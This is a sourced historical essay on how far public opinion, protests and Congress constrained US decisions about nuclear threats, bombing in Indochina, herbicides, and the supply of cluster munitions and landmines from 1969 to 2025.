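Within weeks the Joint Chiefs' staff drew up a list of actions, real or feigned, that might frighten Hanoi. One was a "technical escalation" with atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The staff warned that using such weapons would cause a very strong reaction from the public and Congress, and that the reaction abroad, particularly in Japan, was another reason against it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked instead for less visible actions because the proposals might produce "international and domestic turbulence", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Because these documents were written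 privately at the time, they are good evidence that officials took the expected reaction into account, and that Kissinger looked for ways to pressure Hanoi that Americans would not notice.

On 15 July Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to warn Hanoi that unless the Paris peace talks had produced a solution by 1 November, he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force" and use any means necessary. According to the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the “Madman”* (2023), Duck Hook, the planning behind the threat, began in July as a Navy plan to mine the port of Haiphong. By early October Kissinger's staff had added heavy bombing of urban and industrial targets in North Vietnam.

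Some of these planners considered nuclear weapons. A paper from mid-September included a "clean" nuclear attack, probably meaning one with little fallout, on three passes between North Vietnam and Laos, and nuclear attacks on two railway lines to China. Kissinger reportedly told his staff that the administration's policy was not to use nuclear weapons, but did not exclude using a single device to block a railway pass.

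*Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal* (Burr and Kimball 2006) includes two later documents that raise the issue of nuclear use. On 29 September, Anthony Lake and Roger Morris, two of Kissinger's aides, wrote that Nixon had to decide before the operation began how far he would go, because he could not confront the question of tactical nuclear weapons in the middle of it. A planning document of 2 October raised the question of whether the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons, but its outline of military operations did not include them. According to the Office of the Historian's *Vietnam, January 1969–July 1970*, the official documentary record, Nixon did not see Kissinger's memorandum on the plan. Nuclear attacks were thus a possible addition to Duck Hook, and Nixon could cancel the operation without ever deciding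 about them.

### The protests and the decision not to attack

Antiwar groups had planned nationwide demonstrations, called the Moratorium, for 15 October and more for 13–15 November. These dates fell on either side of Nixon's deadline, which the groups did not know about.

On 27 September Nixon discussed the problem with Kissinger by phone. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, he did not want an attack after 15 October to look like a response to "the rioting at home", and he asked whether they could attack before then. Kissinger said they could, but warned that an early attack would look like a trick to the North Vietnamese. Nixon also feared "a massive adverse reaction" if he attacked in early November and the second round of demonstrations followed. At this point the protests made him want to attack sooner. By Burr and Kimball's dating, he called the operation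 off about a week later.

| Date in 1969 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 September | Nixon asks Kissinger about attacking before 15 October |
| 2–6 October | Nixon cancels Duck Hook, according to Burr and Kimball |
| 8 October | Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, sends Nixon a critique of the Joint Chiefs' related plan |
| 10 October | Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff criticises both the Joint Chiefs' plan and Laird's assessment |
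| 13–30 October | American forces carry out a secret worldwide nuclear alert |
| 15 October | The Moratorium |
| 17 October | Kissinger, by his own later account, advises Nixon to defer a decision on Duck Hook |
| 1 November | The ultimatum expires |
| 13–15 November | The second round of demonstrations |

Nixon later claimed that the protests had undercut his ultimatum to Hanoi. A 2023 television documentary about the antiwar movement goes further and credits the movement with forcing him to abandon escalation. If Nixon meant that the demonstrations had convinced Hanoi he would not dare to attack, he may have dropped the threat because it had stopped working, rather than because he feared losing votes.

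Burr and Kimball count the protests among several reasons Nixon dropped Duck Hook. Laird and William Rogers, the secretary of state, opposed escalation. Nixon doubted he could keep the public's support for the three to six months the operation might take. He worried that the demonstrations would grow, weaken confidence in his leadership and reduce the operation's psychological effect on Hanoi. His threats had not persuaded the North Vietnamese, and the Soviet Union had not helped. Fighting in the South had also declined, which suggested that the South Vietnamese army might be able to take over more of the war.

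Laird told Nixon that the Joint Chiefs had not shown that their plan would be decisive, that it could mean losing more than 100 aircraft in five days, and that the public reaction would be "devastating" if American casualties grew. Morris, who resigned from Kissinger's staff in 1970, recalled that the attack plans were narrowly rejected, mainly because Nixon was unsure of their military effect, and not because of worries about opinion at home or abroad.

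The dates make these reasons harder to weigh. If Nixon had cancelled Duck Hook by 6 October, the written critiques by Laird and Lynn came too late to persuade him, though he already knew that Laird opposed escalation. The Moratorium had not happened yet, so only the prospect of it could have influenced him. But Burr and Kimball write in their later work that Laird's memorandum very likely affected Nixon, and Kissinger's account implies that the question was still open on 17 October. By then the Moratorium, the largest antiwar protest of the war, had taken place.

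Nixon ordered the nuclear alert instead of bombing North Vietnam. Bombers stood ready on the ground, ships shadowed Soviet vessels bound for Haiphong, and B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew over Alaska. Haldeman's diary for 17 October records Kissinger saying that the purpose was "to try to jar Soviets + NVN", meaning North Vietnam. But the State Department's historians found "no definitive explanation" in the documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). The alert did not change Soviet policy or North Vietnam's position in the talks.

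Officials designed the alert so that Soviet intelligence could detect it but the American public would not. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an exercise planned for the same time, with mock orders to use nuclear weapons, could create a hazardous situation, and Laird scaled the exercise back. Fear of protest may have helped to stop a bombing campaign that everyone would have seen, but Nixon still took a nuclear risk in secret.

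### What would show that the protests were a cause

A historian would need evidence that Nixon meant to attack before he began to worry about the protests to conclude that they helped stop him. The telephone call is close to such evidence, since he was discussing when to attack rather than whether to. But he had considered Kissinger's plan in late August without approving it, and in September Kissinger already feared that Nixon's resolve was weakening.

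The most useful missing document would be a note from early October in which Nixon explained why he cancelled the operation, ideally by complaining to Haldeman or Kissinger that he would have gone ahead but for the demonstrators. The case that the protests stopped him would also be strong if he told Laird that the operation would work and cancelled it anyway. If he accepted that the bombing might not break Hanoi, he might have cancelled it even without protests. A historian would still have to separate his fear of losing support at home from his belief that the protests encouraged Hanoi, because only the first is constraint by public opinion.

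The evidence shows that Nixon worried about the coming demonstrations in private, when he had no reason to pretend. They plausibly made the difference in a close decision, but he had enough other reasons that he might have decided the same way without them.

The case that voters prevented a nuclear attack in 1969 is weaker. The demonstrators were protesting the war and did not know about the nuclear options. The clearest link to elections is a second-hand report, which Tannenwald repeats, that Haldeman opposed using nuclear weapons in Vietnam because it might hurt Nixon's chances in the 1972 election.

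### "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb"

In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a large offensive, and Nixon looked for ways to strike back. The White House taping system recorded Kissinger going through the options with him on 25 April. Nixon wanted to bomb the dikes that protected the Red River delta from flooding, and asked if that would drown people. Kissinger estimated 200,000 deaths. Nixon said no, he would rather use the nuclear bomb. When Kissinger replied that this would be too much, Nixon asked if the idea bothered him and told him to "think big".

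Burr and Kimball take the remark fairly seriously. They think Nixon assumed that a nuclear attack on some other target would kill fewer civilians than flooding the delta and would still shock Hanoi and Moscow. Tannenwald thinks the remark expressed frustration. Nixon's behaviour over the next two weeks fits her reading better. On 2 May he rejected nuclear weapons, attacks on the dikes and an invasion of the North, and chose to blockade North Vietnam's ports and bomb more of the country. On 8 May he told the National Security Council that the United States was obviously not going to use nuclear weapons, but should leave the threat "hanging over them".

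Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned American voters in the exchanges that Tannenwald quotes, although the presidential election was months away. On 5 May Nixon said he did not care about civilian casualties. Kissinger answered that he cared because he did not want "the world to be mobilized against you as a butcher," which was a concern about Nixon's reputation, mainly abroad.

Nixon gave different reasons for not using nuclear weapons. In his memoirs he said that an uproar at home and abroad would have damaged American foreign policy. In 1985 he told *Time* that he had rejected them because the targets were not military. Kissinger responded that the government had never considered using nuclear weapons in any crisis, but the planning papers of September 1969 make that hard to believe.

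### Taboo, escalation or futility

The published version of Tannenwald's study, *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* (2007), argues that military and political considerations explain part of the restraint but that a taboo "played a critical role". Officials disagreed about the risk of escalation. The Joint Chiefs thought that China and the Soviet Union were unlikely to intervene, and they were willing to take the risk. Because the danger was so uncertain, Tannenwald reasons, officials without a taboo would have studied nuclear attacks much more seriously. Instead, Johnson's advisers tried to stop the Joint Chiefs from even raising the subject.

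The reaction to Fracture Jaw is strong evidence that officials did not see the bomb as just an ordinary but risky weapon, because if they had, they would have wanted to see the analysis. But they also had a practical reason to avoid it, since news of the planning might leak.

Fear of escalation explains more than the Joint Chiefs' confidence would suggest, because Johnson made the decisions and feared a wider war much more than they did. Tannenwald herself calls that fear the dominant motive for McNamara and others. She adds that the taboo made escalation look more dangerous, since a nuclear explosion would alarm Moscow and Beijing less if everyone regarded the bomb as just another weapon. Her argument is plausible, but it makes the effects of the taboo and the fear of escalation very hard to test separately. Burr and Kimball make them even harder to separate by counting escalation, military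 usefulness and public opinion as parts of the taboo.

The argument that nuclear weapons would have been futile is strongest for the war the United States actually fought. They were poorly suited to finding and killing guerrillas, and even the physicist Edward Teller, a lifelong advocate of nuclear arms, called people who wanted to use them in Vietnam idiots. North Vietnam's leaders had expected a nuclear attack since 1964 and planned to go on fighting after millions of casualties. The argument is weaker for a war with China, where American commanders believed the weapons would make a real difference. China did not send in its armies, so Johnson never faced the situation in which his generals most wanted to use nuclear weapons.

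Tannenwald argues that Johnson and his closest advisers shared the nuclear taboo, so voters did not have to restrain them. Nixon, in her view, did not share it, and public opinion was the main restraint on him. The documents support a broader version of that claim. They show that Nixon and Kissinger worried about demonstrators, Congress, foreign governments and their own officials, but they do not show Nixon deciding to use a nuclear weapon and then changing his mind because of American voters.

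## Bombing and herbicides in Indochina: where Congress stepped in

American aircraft stopped bombing Cambodia on 15 August 1973 because Congress had prohibited further spending on it. Nixon had vetoed an earlier version of the ban and wanted the bombing to continue. Of the cases from Japan to Vietnam, this is the clearest example of domestic politics ending a way of fighting that a president still wanted to use. The ban took effect only after American aircraft had been bombing Cambodia for more than four years, and sustained attacks on North Vietnam had begun in 1965.

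### Johnson's limits on bombing the North

Johnson began the sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965. He and a few advisers approved the targets, often over lunch on Tuesdays, and for years they kept most aircraft away from central Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and a strip along the Chinese border. According to the foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), an official history, the air force had never operated under so many restraints and to so little effect.

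Most of these limits came from fear of China and the Soviet Union. Lin (2004), in *China and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, argues that Johnson escalated gradually because China might intervene. The same fear restricted the B-52, the air force's heavy bomber, to a very limited role over the North for much of the war, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *To Hanoi and Back*. In a *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, George Ball warned that if the United States bombed North Vietnam's airfields, North Vietnamese pilots might start flying from bases in China, and Johnson would then have to decide whether to attack those bases. He also warned that bombing the North's oil stores would put it under great pressure to attack the exposed oil supplies in Saigon's harbour, perhaps with Chinese help, and that the United States would then feel pressure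 to escalate again. The Soviet Union, he added, might supply missiles aimed at the harbour or at American ships.

Many voters wanted more force. In early February 1968, just after the Tet offensive began, 61 percent of Americans told Gallup that they were "hawks", who wanted to step up the military effort, and 23 percent said they were "doves". Congress had also pushed for more force. In August 1967 a Senate subcommittee under John Stennis held hearings at which generals attacked the restrictions on the bombing, and Johnson approved more targets around that time, some of them close to China.

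Nixon's actions in 1972 also suggest that concern about China had been a stronger restraint than public opinion. After visiting Beijing that February, he mined Haiphong harbor and sent B-52s against the North. He did this in an election year and went on to win 49 states.

Public opinion probably had more influence on Johnson's decision to wind down the bombing. On 31 March 1968 he stopped it over most of the North and announced that he would not run again, and he ended the rest on 1 November. By late March the share of hawks in Gallup's polling had fallen to 41 percent, about level with the doves. Holl (1989), in a dissertation on how the United States ended the war, treats Johnson's decision as partly political, since presidents cannot ignore domestic politics. But Johnson also wanted to start peace talks, and advisers who had supported the war were telling him that he could not win it without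 unacceptable losses.

### The secret bombing of Cambodia

In March 1969 Nixon sent B-52s to attack North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. Over 14 months the bombers flew more than 3,600 missions there and dropped about 110,000 tons of bombs.

The military hid the raids from the public and most of its own officers. Crews took off to attack targets in South Vietnam, and controllers redirected them in flight to targets in Cambodia. Officers then destroyed the records of the real strikes and reported that the bombs had fallen on the original targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*. Major Hal Knight, who supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, received the real coordinates from a courier sent by the American headquarters in Saigon. The false coordinates went into the Pentagon's computers, according to American Heritage.

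Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he kept the raids secret partly to avoid forcing Cambodia's ruler, Norodom Sihanouk, to protest, and partly to provoke as little outcry as possible at home so soon after taking office. Expecting an outcry led him to hide the bombing but not to give it up. The administration did tell a few senior members of Congress who supported the war, including Stennis and Richard Russell, another leading member of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

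In May 1969 the *New York Times* reported the secret raids on Cambodia, but the story drew little public reaction. No American troops had openly entered the country, and the government did not confirm the report. The White House responded by having the FBI tap the telephones of officials and journalists to find the source.

The full story came out only when Knight testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973. The Pentagon then acknowledged that Nixon and Melvin Laird, his first defense secretary, had authorised the raids. Laird and Henry Kissinger denied knowing that anyone had falsified the records, according to *This Day In History*. The Pentagon also admitted omitting the secret raids from a report it had sent the Senate that June, and Senator Stuart Symington complained that the Pentagon had obtained money under false pretences (The VVA Veteran).

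By then Congress had passed the law that ended the bombing of Cambodia, so Knight's public testimony cannot explain why it did so. Some senators did have suspicions before the final votes, since they had asked about falsified bombing reports at a 13 June hearing listed by Clemson University. Congress did not punish Nixon for the deception. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee rejected an article of impeachment over Cambodia by 26 votes to 12, although it approved others concerning Watergate.

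### The invasion of Cambodia and the first limits

The reaction was very different in April 1970, when the administration announced it would support a South Vietnamese attack into Cambodia. Senators of both parties moved to cut off funds the same day, as Finney (1970) reported in *U.S. Had No Hand in Sihanouk's Fall*. On 30 April Nixon said American ground troops were going in too.

The antiwar movement had been fading until then. The committee that organized the October 1969 Moratorium had closed its national office on 19 April for lack of money and support, according to Kent State University's *Blood of Isaac*. Nixon's announcement set off protests on hundreds of campuses, and on 4 May National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio.

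When Congress uses its control over spending to stop a military operation, it often attaches the ban to a large spending bill. The president has to sign or veto the whole bill, so rejecting the ban also means rejecting money the government needs. In the defence budget for fiscal 1970, Congress barred American ground combat troops from Laos and Thailand.

In 1970 Senators John Sherman Cooper, a Republican, and Frank Church, a Democrat, proposed a broader ban for Cambodia, covering ground troops, advisers and combat in direct support of Cambodian forces. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 37, but the House set it aside by 237 to 153. The version that became law in January 1971 covered only ground troops and advisers, and the bombing continued. American ground troops had already left Cambodia by the end of June 1970.

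The Senate was slow to support a ban on bombing, as shown by the votes in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* and one in Voteview's roll-call database, *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 154*.

| Year | Proposal in the Senate | For and against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Withdraw from Vietnam by the end of 1971 | 39–55 | Rejected |
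| 1971 | Stop paying for military operations in Indochina after 1 June 1972, with exceptions such as protecting the withdrawal | 44–52 | Rejected |
| 1971 | Stop all bombing in Indochina unless needed to protect withdrawing troops | 19–64 | Rejected |
| 1972 | Withdraw within four months if North Vietnam released its American prisoners | 49–47 | Passed, then dropped in negotiations with the House |
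| May 1973 | Bar all funds for combat in Cambodia and Laos | 63–19 | Passed Congress, then vetoed by Nixon |

Congress also tried to restrain Nixon without cutting off funds. In January 1971 it repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Johnson had used as authority for the war, but the fighting continued for two more years. Later in 1971 it called on Nixon to set a final date for withdrawing all American forces, subject to the return of prisoners. Nixon signed the bill but said this part was "without binding force or effect" and would not change his policies. The Congressional Research Service judges that cutting off funds may have been more effective than these measures.

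### The December 1972 bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong

Kissinger and the North Vietnamese agreed on peace terms in October 1972, but South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected them. Nixon sent Kissinger back to Paris to renegotiate 69 points on Thieu's behalf. The North Vietnamese then reopened points of their own, and by mid-November the talks were close to collapse, according to Carland and Keefer's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume IX, Vietnam*.

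On 18 December large numbers of B-52s began attacking the Hanoi and Haiphong areas. The campaign lasted until 29 December, with a pause for Christmas. North Vietnam said that more than 1,300 people had died in Hanoi. The United States lost 15 B-52s.

The timing protected Nixon from both voters and Congress. He had won re-election six weeks earlier and could not run again, and Congress was not in session. But he was still thinking about reactions at home. The Nixon Presidential Library and Museum's *Tape Subject Log* (2008) for 14 December lists a cut-off of funds, demonstrators and the coming inauguration among the subjects of a White House conversation. The log lists only subjects, so it does not show what Nixon concluded about them.

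On 29 December, as the bombing was ending, Kissinger and Nixon discussed a report from Hanoi, the resumption of negotiations and calls to congressional leaders of both parties, according to the log of the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 158-26*. The next morning they talked about explaining the halt to Congress, possible hearings, and a statement by William Saxbe, a Republican senator who had said that Nixon seemed to have left his senses (Nixon Presidential Library and Museum).

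When Congress returned in early January, House Democrats voted 154 to 75 in caucus to stop paying for the war once American troops could leave safely and the prisoners were free. Senate Democrats did the same by 36 to 12. The votes were not binding, and the bombing of Hanoi had already stopped. Nixon had reason to finish before Congress met, so the prospect of a cut-off may have shortened the campaign. But North Vietnam had also agreed to resume the talks, as Nixon said he wanted. In *The Christmas Bombing of Hanoi was Justified* (1973), an interview from February, Kissinger defended the attacks as part of the effort to get an agreement.

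The United States and North Vietnam signed that agreement on 27 January 1973. The last American troops left South Vietnam in March, and the prisoners came home.

### The bargain over the cut-off

The bombing of Cambodia continued after the peace agreement, now mainly to help the Cambodian government against the communist Khmer Rouge. The Pentagon asked to move $430 million from other programmes to pay for operations in Southeast Asia, including these raids. On 10 May the House refused by 219 votes to 188. Joseph Addabbo, who proposed the refusal, argued that the Pentagon needed Congress's approval for a new war more than it needed the money. The House also voted 219 to 180 against postponing a related ban on using the bill's money for combat in Cambodia (Voteview).

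The Senate went further on 31 May, also barring the use of money from any earlier law. The House accepted this wider ban on 25 June by 235 votes to 172. A proposal to delay the ban until 1 September failed on a tie, 204 to 204 (Voteview).

Two days later Nixon (1973), in *Veto of the Supplemental Appropriations Bill*, rejected the whole bill. He argued that halting the bombing would remove the communists' reason to negotiate in Cambodia, could let them win there, and would damage American credibility worldwide. He also acknowledged that he urgently needed the rest of the bill, because nine agencies would soon lose authority to pay their employees and the Social Security Administration might be unable to send benefits to 25 million people.

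Nixon's opponents had majorities in both houses but could not override his veto, which required two thirds of each. The House voted 241 to 173 to override, 35 votes short. The Senate responded the same day by voting 67 to 29 to attach the ban to the bill raising the federal debt limit (Voteview). Nixon could keep vetoing, but each veto would hold up another essential bill. Congress, too, risked blame for a shutdown, because the fiscal year ended on 30 June.

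On 29 June, the House debated a compromise bill that allowed the bombing to continue until 15 August (Congressional Record, 1973). Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told members that Nixon would sign it, would veto any bill with an earlier cutoff, and would ask Congress for authority if he wanted to take military action in Southeast Asia after 15 August. Robert Giaimo, a Democrat, trusted Ford but not the unnamed White House officials behind the promise. Ford later announced that he had just spoken to Nixon for about ten minutes and that Nixon had confirmed all of it.

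Opponents of the bombing disagreed about whether to accept the compromise. Don Edwards said the delay would license six weeks of slaughter in a small, defenceless country. Paul Findley, a Republican, compared the compromise to a 45-day Gulf of Tonkin resolution, since Congress would be approving acts of war it had never approved before. He suspected that members were giving way mainly because they wanted to leave for the Fourth of July holiday. Paul McCloskey, another Republican, was prepared to vote for it because Nixon's signature would re-establish Congress's power to stop the war.

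The House rejected an immediate cut-off by 236 votes to 169 (Voteview), then passed the compromise by 278 to 124. The Senate approved it by 72 to 14. Congress had extended the ban to North and South Vietnam during the negotiations. Nixon signed the compromise on 1 July. In his *Statement on Signing the Second Supplemental and Continuing Appropriations Bills*, Nixon (1973) still objected to a sudden halt but said he would turn to Congress if he needed to act later in the year.

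American aircraft bombed Cambodia until the deadline, then stopped. They dropped about 250,000 tons of bombs there in 1973, more than twice the tonnage of the secret campaign.

Extending the ban to Vietnam may have mattered even more. In November 1972 Nixon had privately promised Thieu "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the agreement, and the Congressional Research Service thinks he undoubtedly had bombing in mind. Under the ban, he could not keep that promise without asking Congress. The ban was still in force when South Vietnam collapsed in the spring of 1975. *The Impact of U.S. Domestic Law on the Last Days* (Carhart 1975) examines how the ban and the War Powers Resolution of November 1973 limited what the United States could do.

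Nixon's veto message, written days before he gave in, leaves little doubt that he would have continued bombing Cambodia if Congress had let him. It is less certain how far members of Congress were acting on voters' wishes. Some said they were. Ray Madden told colleagues to think about "what the people back home are thinking about", and Jerome Waldie said that people wanted the war to end that day, not in August. Others cited the constitution, the cost or the deaths of Cambodian peasants. Members can invoke voters to support a view they already hold, just as presidents can. But every House seat was up for election in November 1974, and even longstanding supporters of the war voted for the deadline.

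### Why Congress waited until 1973

Congress had found it hard to cut off funds while American troops were in Indochina, because members feared that doing so would endanger the troops or leave prisoners behind. Most of the earlier proposals therefore made exceptions for both. By April 1973 the troops and prisoners were home, and members could vote against the bombing without seeming to abandon them. This probably explains much of the increase from 19 senators voting to stop the bombing in 1971 to 63 voting to stop it in Cambodia and Laos in 1973.

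The draft and American casualties had turned many people against the war, but Nixon reduced both long before the bombing ended. The number of American troops in Vietnam fell from 539,000 in June 1969 to 47,000 three years later. American deaths fell from about 16,900 in 1968 to about 760 in 1972, and the last draft call came that December. Withdrawing troops made the war less politically damaging while the air force went on bombing. When Congress acted, the war was doing less harm to American families than at any time since 1965, so current casualties cannot have been the main cause. But years of losses had left members with little patience for a new war in Cambodia.

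Nixon was also much weaker politically than in 1972. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, concludes that Watergate eroded his credibility until the public and Congress stopped listening to his arguments for continued support of South Vietnam. On 25 June, the day the House accepted the Senate's ban, his former lawyer John Dean began testifying to the Senate that Nixon had taken part in the cover-up. A more popular president might have held out for a later date, or no date at all, since he needed only a third of one chamber to sustain a veto.

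The bombing of Cambodia continued for 11 weeks after the Senate vote of 31 May 1973, even though majorities in both houses opposed it. Congress could act that quickly only because this bombing was public. Most members did not know about the earlier secret raids, so they could not vote to stop them.

### Herbicides

American aircraft sprayed nearly 20 million gallons of herbicides over South Vietnam between 1962 and 1971 to strip the forests that hid enemy troops and destroy crops that might feed them. The most common was Agent Orange, a mixture of 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. The government did not hide the programme as it hid the raids on Cambodia, but most Americans took little notice of it.

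Scientists objected first. In February 1967 more than 5,000 of them, including 17 Nobel laureates, petitioned Johnson to stop using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. They argued that using these weapons would weaken the barriers against more dangerous chemical and biological ones. The spraying continued and peaked that year.

Health findings had more effect. A laboratory working for the National Cancer Institute had found that 2,4,5-T caused birth defects in mice and rats, and its results became public in the autumn of 1969. Later research attributed much of the damage to dioxin, a manufacturing contaminant. American farmers and householders also used 2,4,5-T, so the danger was not limited to people in Vietnam. On 15 April 1970 the government suspended several domestic uses of 2,4,5-T, and the Pentagon suspended Agent Orange the same day.

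The Nixon administration did not want to give up herbicides altogether. In 1969 Nixon promised that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first. The government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) states that this promise did not cover herbicides or tear gas. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) still treats the ban on Agent Orange as temporary. Officials planned to study whether they would want herbicides in future wars, and the National Academy of Sciences was to report on the health and ecological effects by January 1972.

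By then the aerial spraying of herbicides had largely ended. In December 1970 a team from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, led by the biologist Matthew Meselson, reported that spraying had severely damaged mangrove forests and that the destruction of crops had mainly hurt civilians. The White House announced that month that it would phase out the programme, and air force planes flew their last spraying mission in January 1971. The scientists' findings were probably not the only reason, since American forces were leaving Vietnam anyway and had less need to clear forests.

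On herbicides, the Senate used its power over treaties, which a president can ratify only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. In August 1970 Nixon asked it to approve the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on gas warfare. The Foreign Relations Committee refused to proceed while the administration insisted that the treaty did not cover herbicides and tear gas. The deadlock lasted until December 1974, when President Ford agreed to renounce most first uses of both as a matter of national policy. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously within days.

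*Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) carried out the bargain on 8 April 1975. The United States renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation inside its bases and around their immediate defensive perimeters, under the same regulations that applied at home. It also renounced the first use of tear gas and similar agents, except to save lives in defensive situations, such as when an enemy used civilians to screen an attack. Any use of either in war required the president's advance approval (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975).

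The order bound future commanders, but Ford gave up little by issuing it. American troops had left Vietnam two years earlier, and the exceptions still allowed the uses that most directly protected troops. Most voters played a small part in this outcome. A few thousand scientists raised the issue and produced some of the evidence, and senators who agreed with them held up a treaty that two presidents wanted.

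## Cluster munitions and landmines since 2023

In the 1990s and 2000s, campaigners publicised the harm that antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions did to civilians and persuaded most governments to ban them. Antipersonnel landmines explode when someone steps on or disturbs them. The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer them. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some of these bombs fail to explode and can kill civilians decades later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, often called the Oslo convention, bans these weapons in the same way.

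The United States joined neither treaty, but on landmines it long behaved much like a member. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the country stopped making new mines, exported none before 2024 and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Between 2023 and 2025, it sent Ukraine cluster munitions and landmines and loosened its own limits on mines, and five European democracies decided to leave the Ottawa Convention. If public aversion to a weapon restrains leaders, these decisions should have hurt them politically.

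### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

The Biden administration announced on 7 July 2023 that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Are Prohibited by the Majority of the World's Nations* (2023), published the day before, criticised Biden's plan to waive American export law to send them. Jacobson and Diaz Muñoz's *Cluster munitions, Ukraine and President Joe Biden* (2023) explained that the weapons suited the fighting because they are effective against soldiers in trenches. The munitions also added to Ukraine's supply of shells. Jack Watling, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *U.S. Cluster Munitions Arrive in Ukraine, but Impact on Battlefield Remains Unclear* (2023), expected a modest effect at first and the real benefit later in the year, when Ukraine would have much more ammunition than without the American shipments.

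More Americans opposed the decision than supported it. A Quinnipiac University survey conducted from 13 to 17 July (*Nearly Half of Voters Would Consider a Third-Party Presidential Candidate in 2024*) found that 51 percent disapproved and 39 percent approved. The question mentioned human rights groups' concerns about civilians, which may have increased disapproval. In the same week, YouGov (2023) found that 42 percent were opposed, 33 percent were in favour and a quarter took neither side.

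Opposition to all military aid to Ukraine explains only part of this result, because YouGov found more support for sending tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles than for sending cluster bombs. Many Americans seem to have wanted to arm Ukraine, but not with cluster bombs. Just before the decision, Ipsos (2023) found that 65 percent thought the United States should provide Ukraine with weapons.

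Opponents in the House of Representatives tried three times to stop the transfers.

| Date | What the proposal would have barred | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2023 | Transfers to Ukraine | 147–276 |
| 27 September 2023 | Transfers to any country | 160–269 |
| 13 June 2024 | Transfers to any country | 134–286 |

The first proposal began as a worldwide ban with sponsors from both parties. All nine Republicans on the House Rules Committee, which decides what members may vote on, blocked that version, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. They instead put forward a ban covering only Ukraine, sponsored by Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican whom many Democrats strongly disliked. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, reported speculation that supporters of the transfers had chosen Greene so that the proposal would fail.

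The September vote suggests that this had some effect, but not enough to change the outcome. Matt Gaetz, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, led a new attempt at a worldwide ban (The Intercept, 2023). Democratic support rose from 49 votes (*House Votes Down Amendment to Block Cluster Bomb Shipments to Ukraine*) to 75 (NTD, *House Rejects Amendment to Stop Sending Cluster Bombs to Ukraine*, 2023), while Republican support fell from 98 to 85. The ban was still 55 votes short of a majority, and BillSponsor's *House Amendment 974 to House Bill 8070* (2024) records that support fell the next year.

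Not every vote for a ban was an objection to cluster munitions. Gaetz, for example, had also opposed other aid to Ukraine. Opponents of cluster munitions never came close to a majority in the House, unlike opponents of the bombing of Cambodia in 1973.

### American policy on landmines

Biden's decision on landmines was a sharper reversal. He had called the first Trump administration's permissive policy "reckless", and in 2022 he barred the export of American antipersonnel mines and their use outside the Korean peninsula. In November 2024 he approved sending them to Ukraine (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Officials said Russia was relying more on infantry, which mines could slow. In December they announced a second shipment.

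By then voters could no longer punish Biden. He had dropped out of the presidential race in July, and his party had lost the election two weeks before his defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained the decision to reporters. Biden may have waited until the election was over, but the timing also fits the military explanation, and the approaching change of president gave him another reason to act quickly.

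Donald Trump then rescinded Biden's 2022 policy, which had limited American forces' use of mines. The Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War (2025), announced the change in a memorandum of 2 December 2025. Under an interim policy, American forces could use mines anywhere in the world until a review produced a permanent policy. The heads of the regional and other major commands could authorise mines when a mission required them in a major conflict or other exceptional circumstances, and had to notify the secretary only afterwards, as soon as practicable. The public learned of the memorandum on 19 December, when the *Washington Post* reported it.

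The new policy still barred American forces from using mines that remain dangerous indefinitely, and required every mine to be designed to destroy itself within 30 days. The department described its standards as stricter in some respects than the international rules the United States had accepted. Austin had answered humanitarian objections by promising to send Ukraine only mines that destroy themselves. The stigma therefore still influenced which mines American officials would use or supply. But self-destructing mines also suit an army that expects to advance over the same ground, and neither Austin's remarks nor the memorandum mentioned voters.

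American landmine policy has mostly changed with the president. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes how Barack Obama restricted mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden later restored it. Voters thus determined the policy indirectly, by choosing presidents, but few can have based that choice on landmines. The second Trump administration also moved ahead with plans for cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026).

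### Leaving the treaties

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty, a step that an article on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian news service, called unprecedented. Euronews' *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty* reported that the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty that same month, citing the military threat from Russia.

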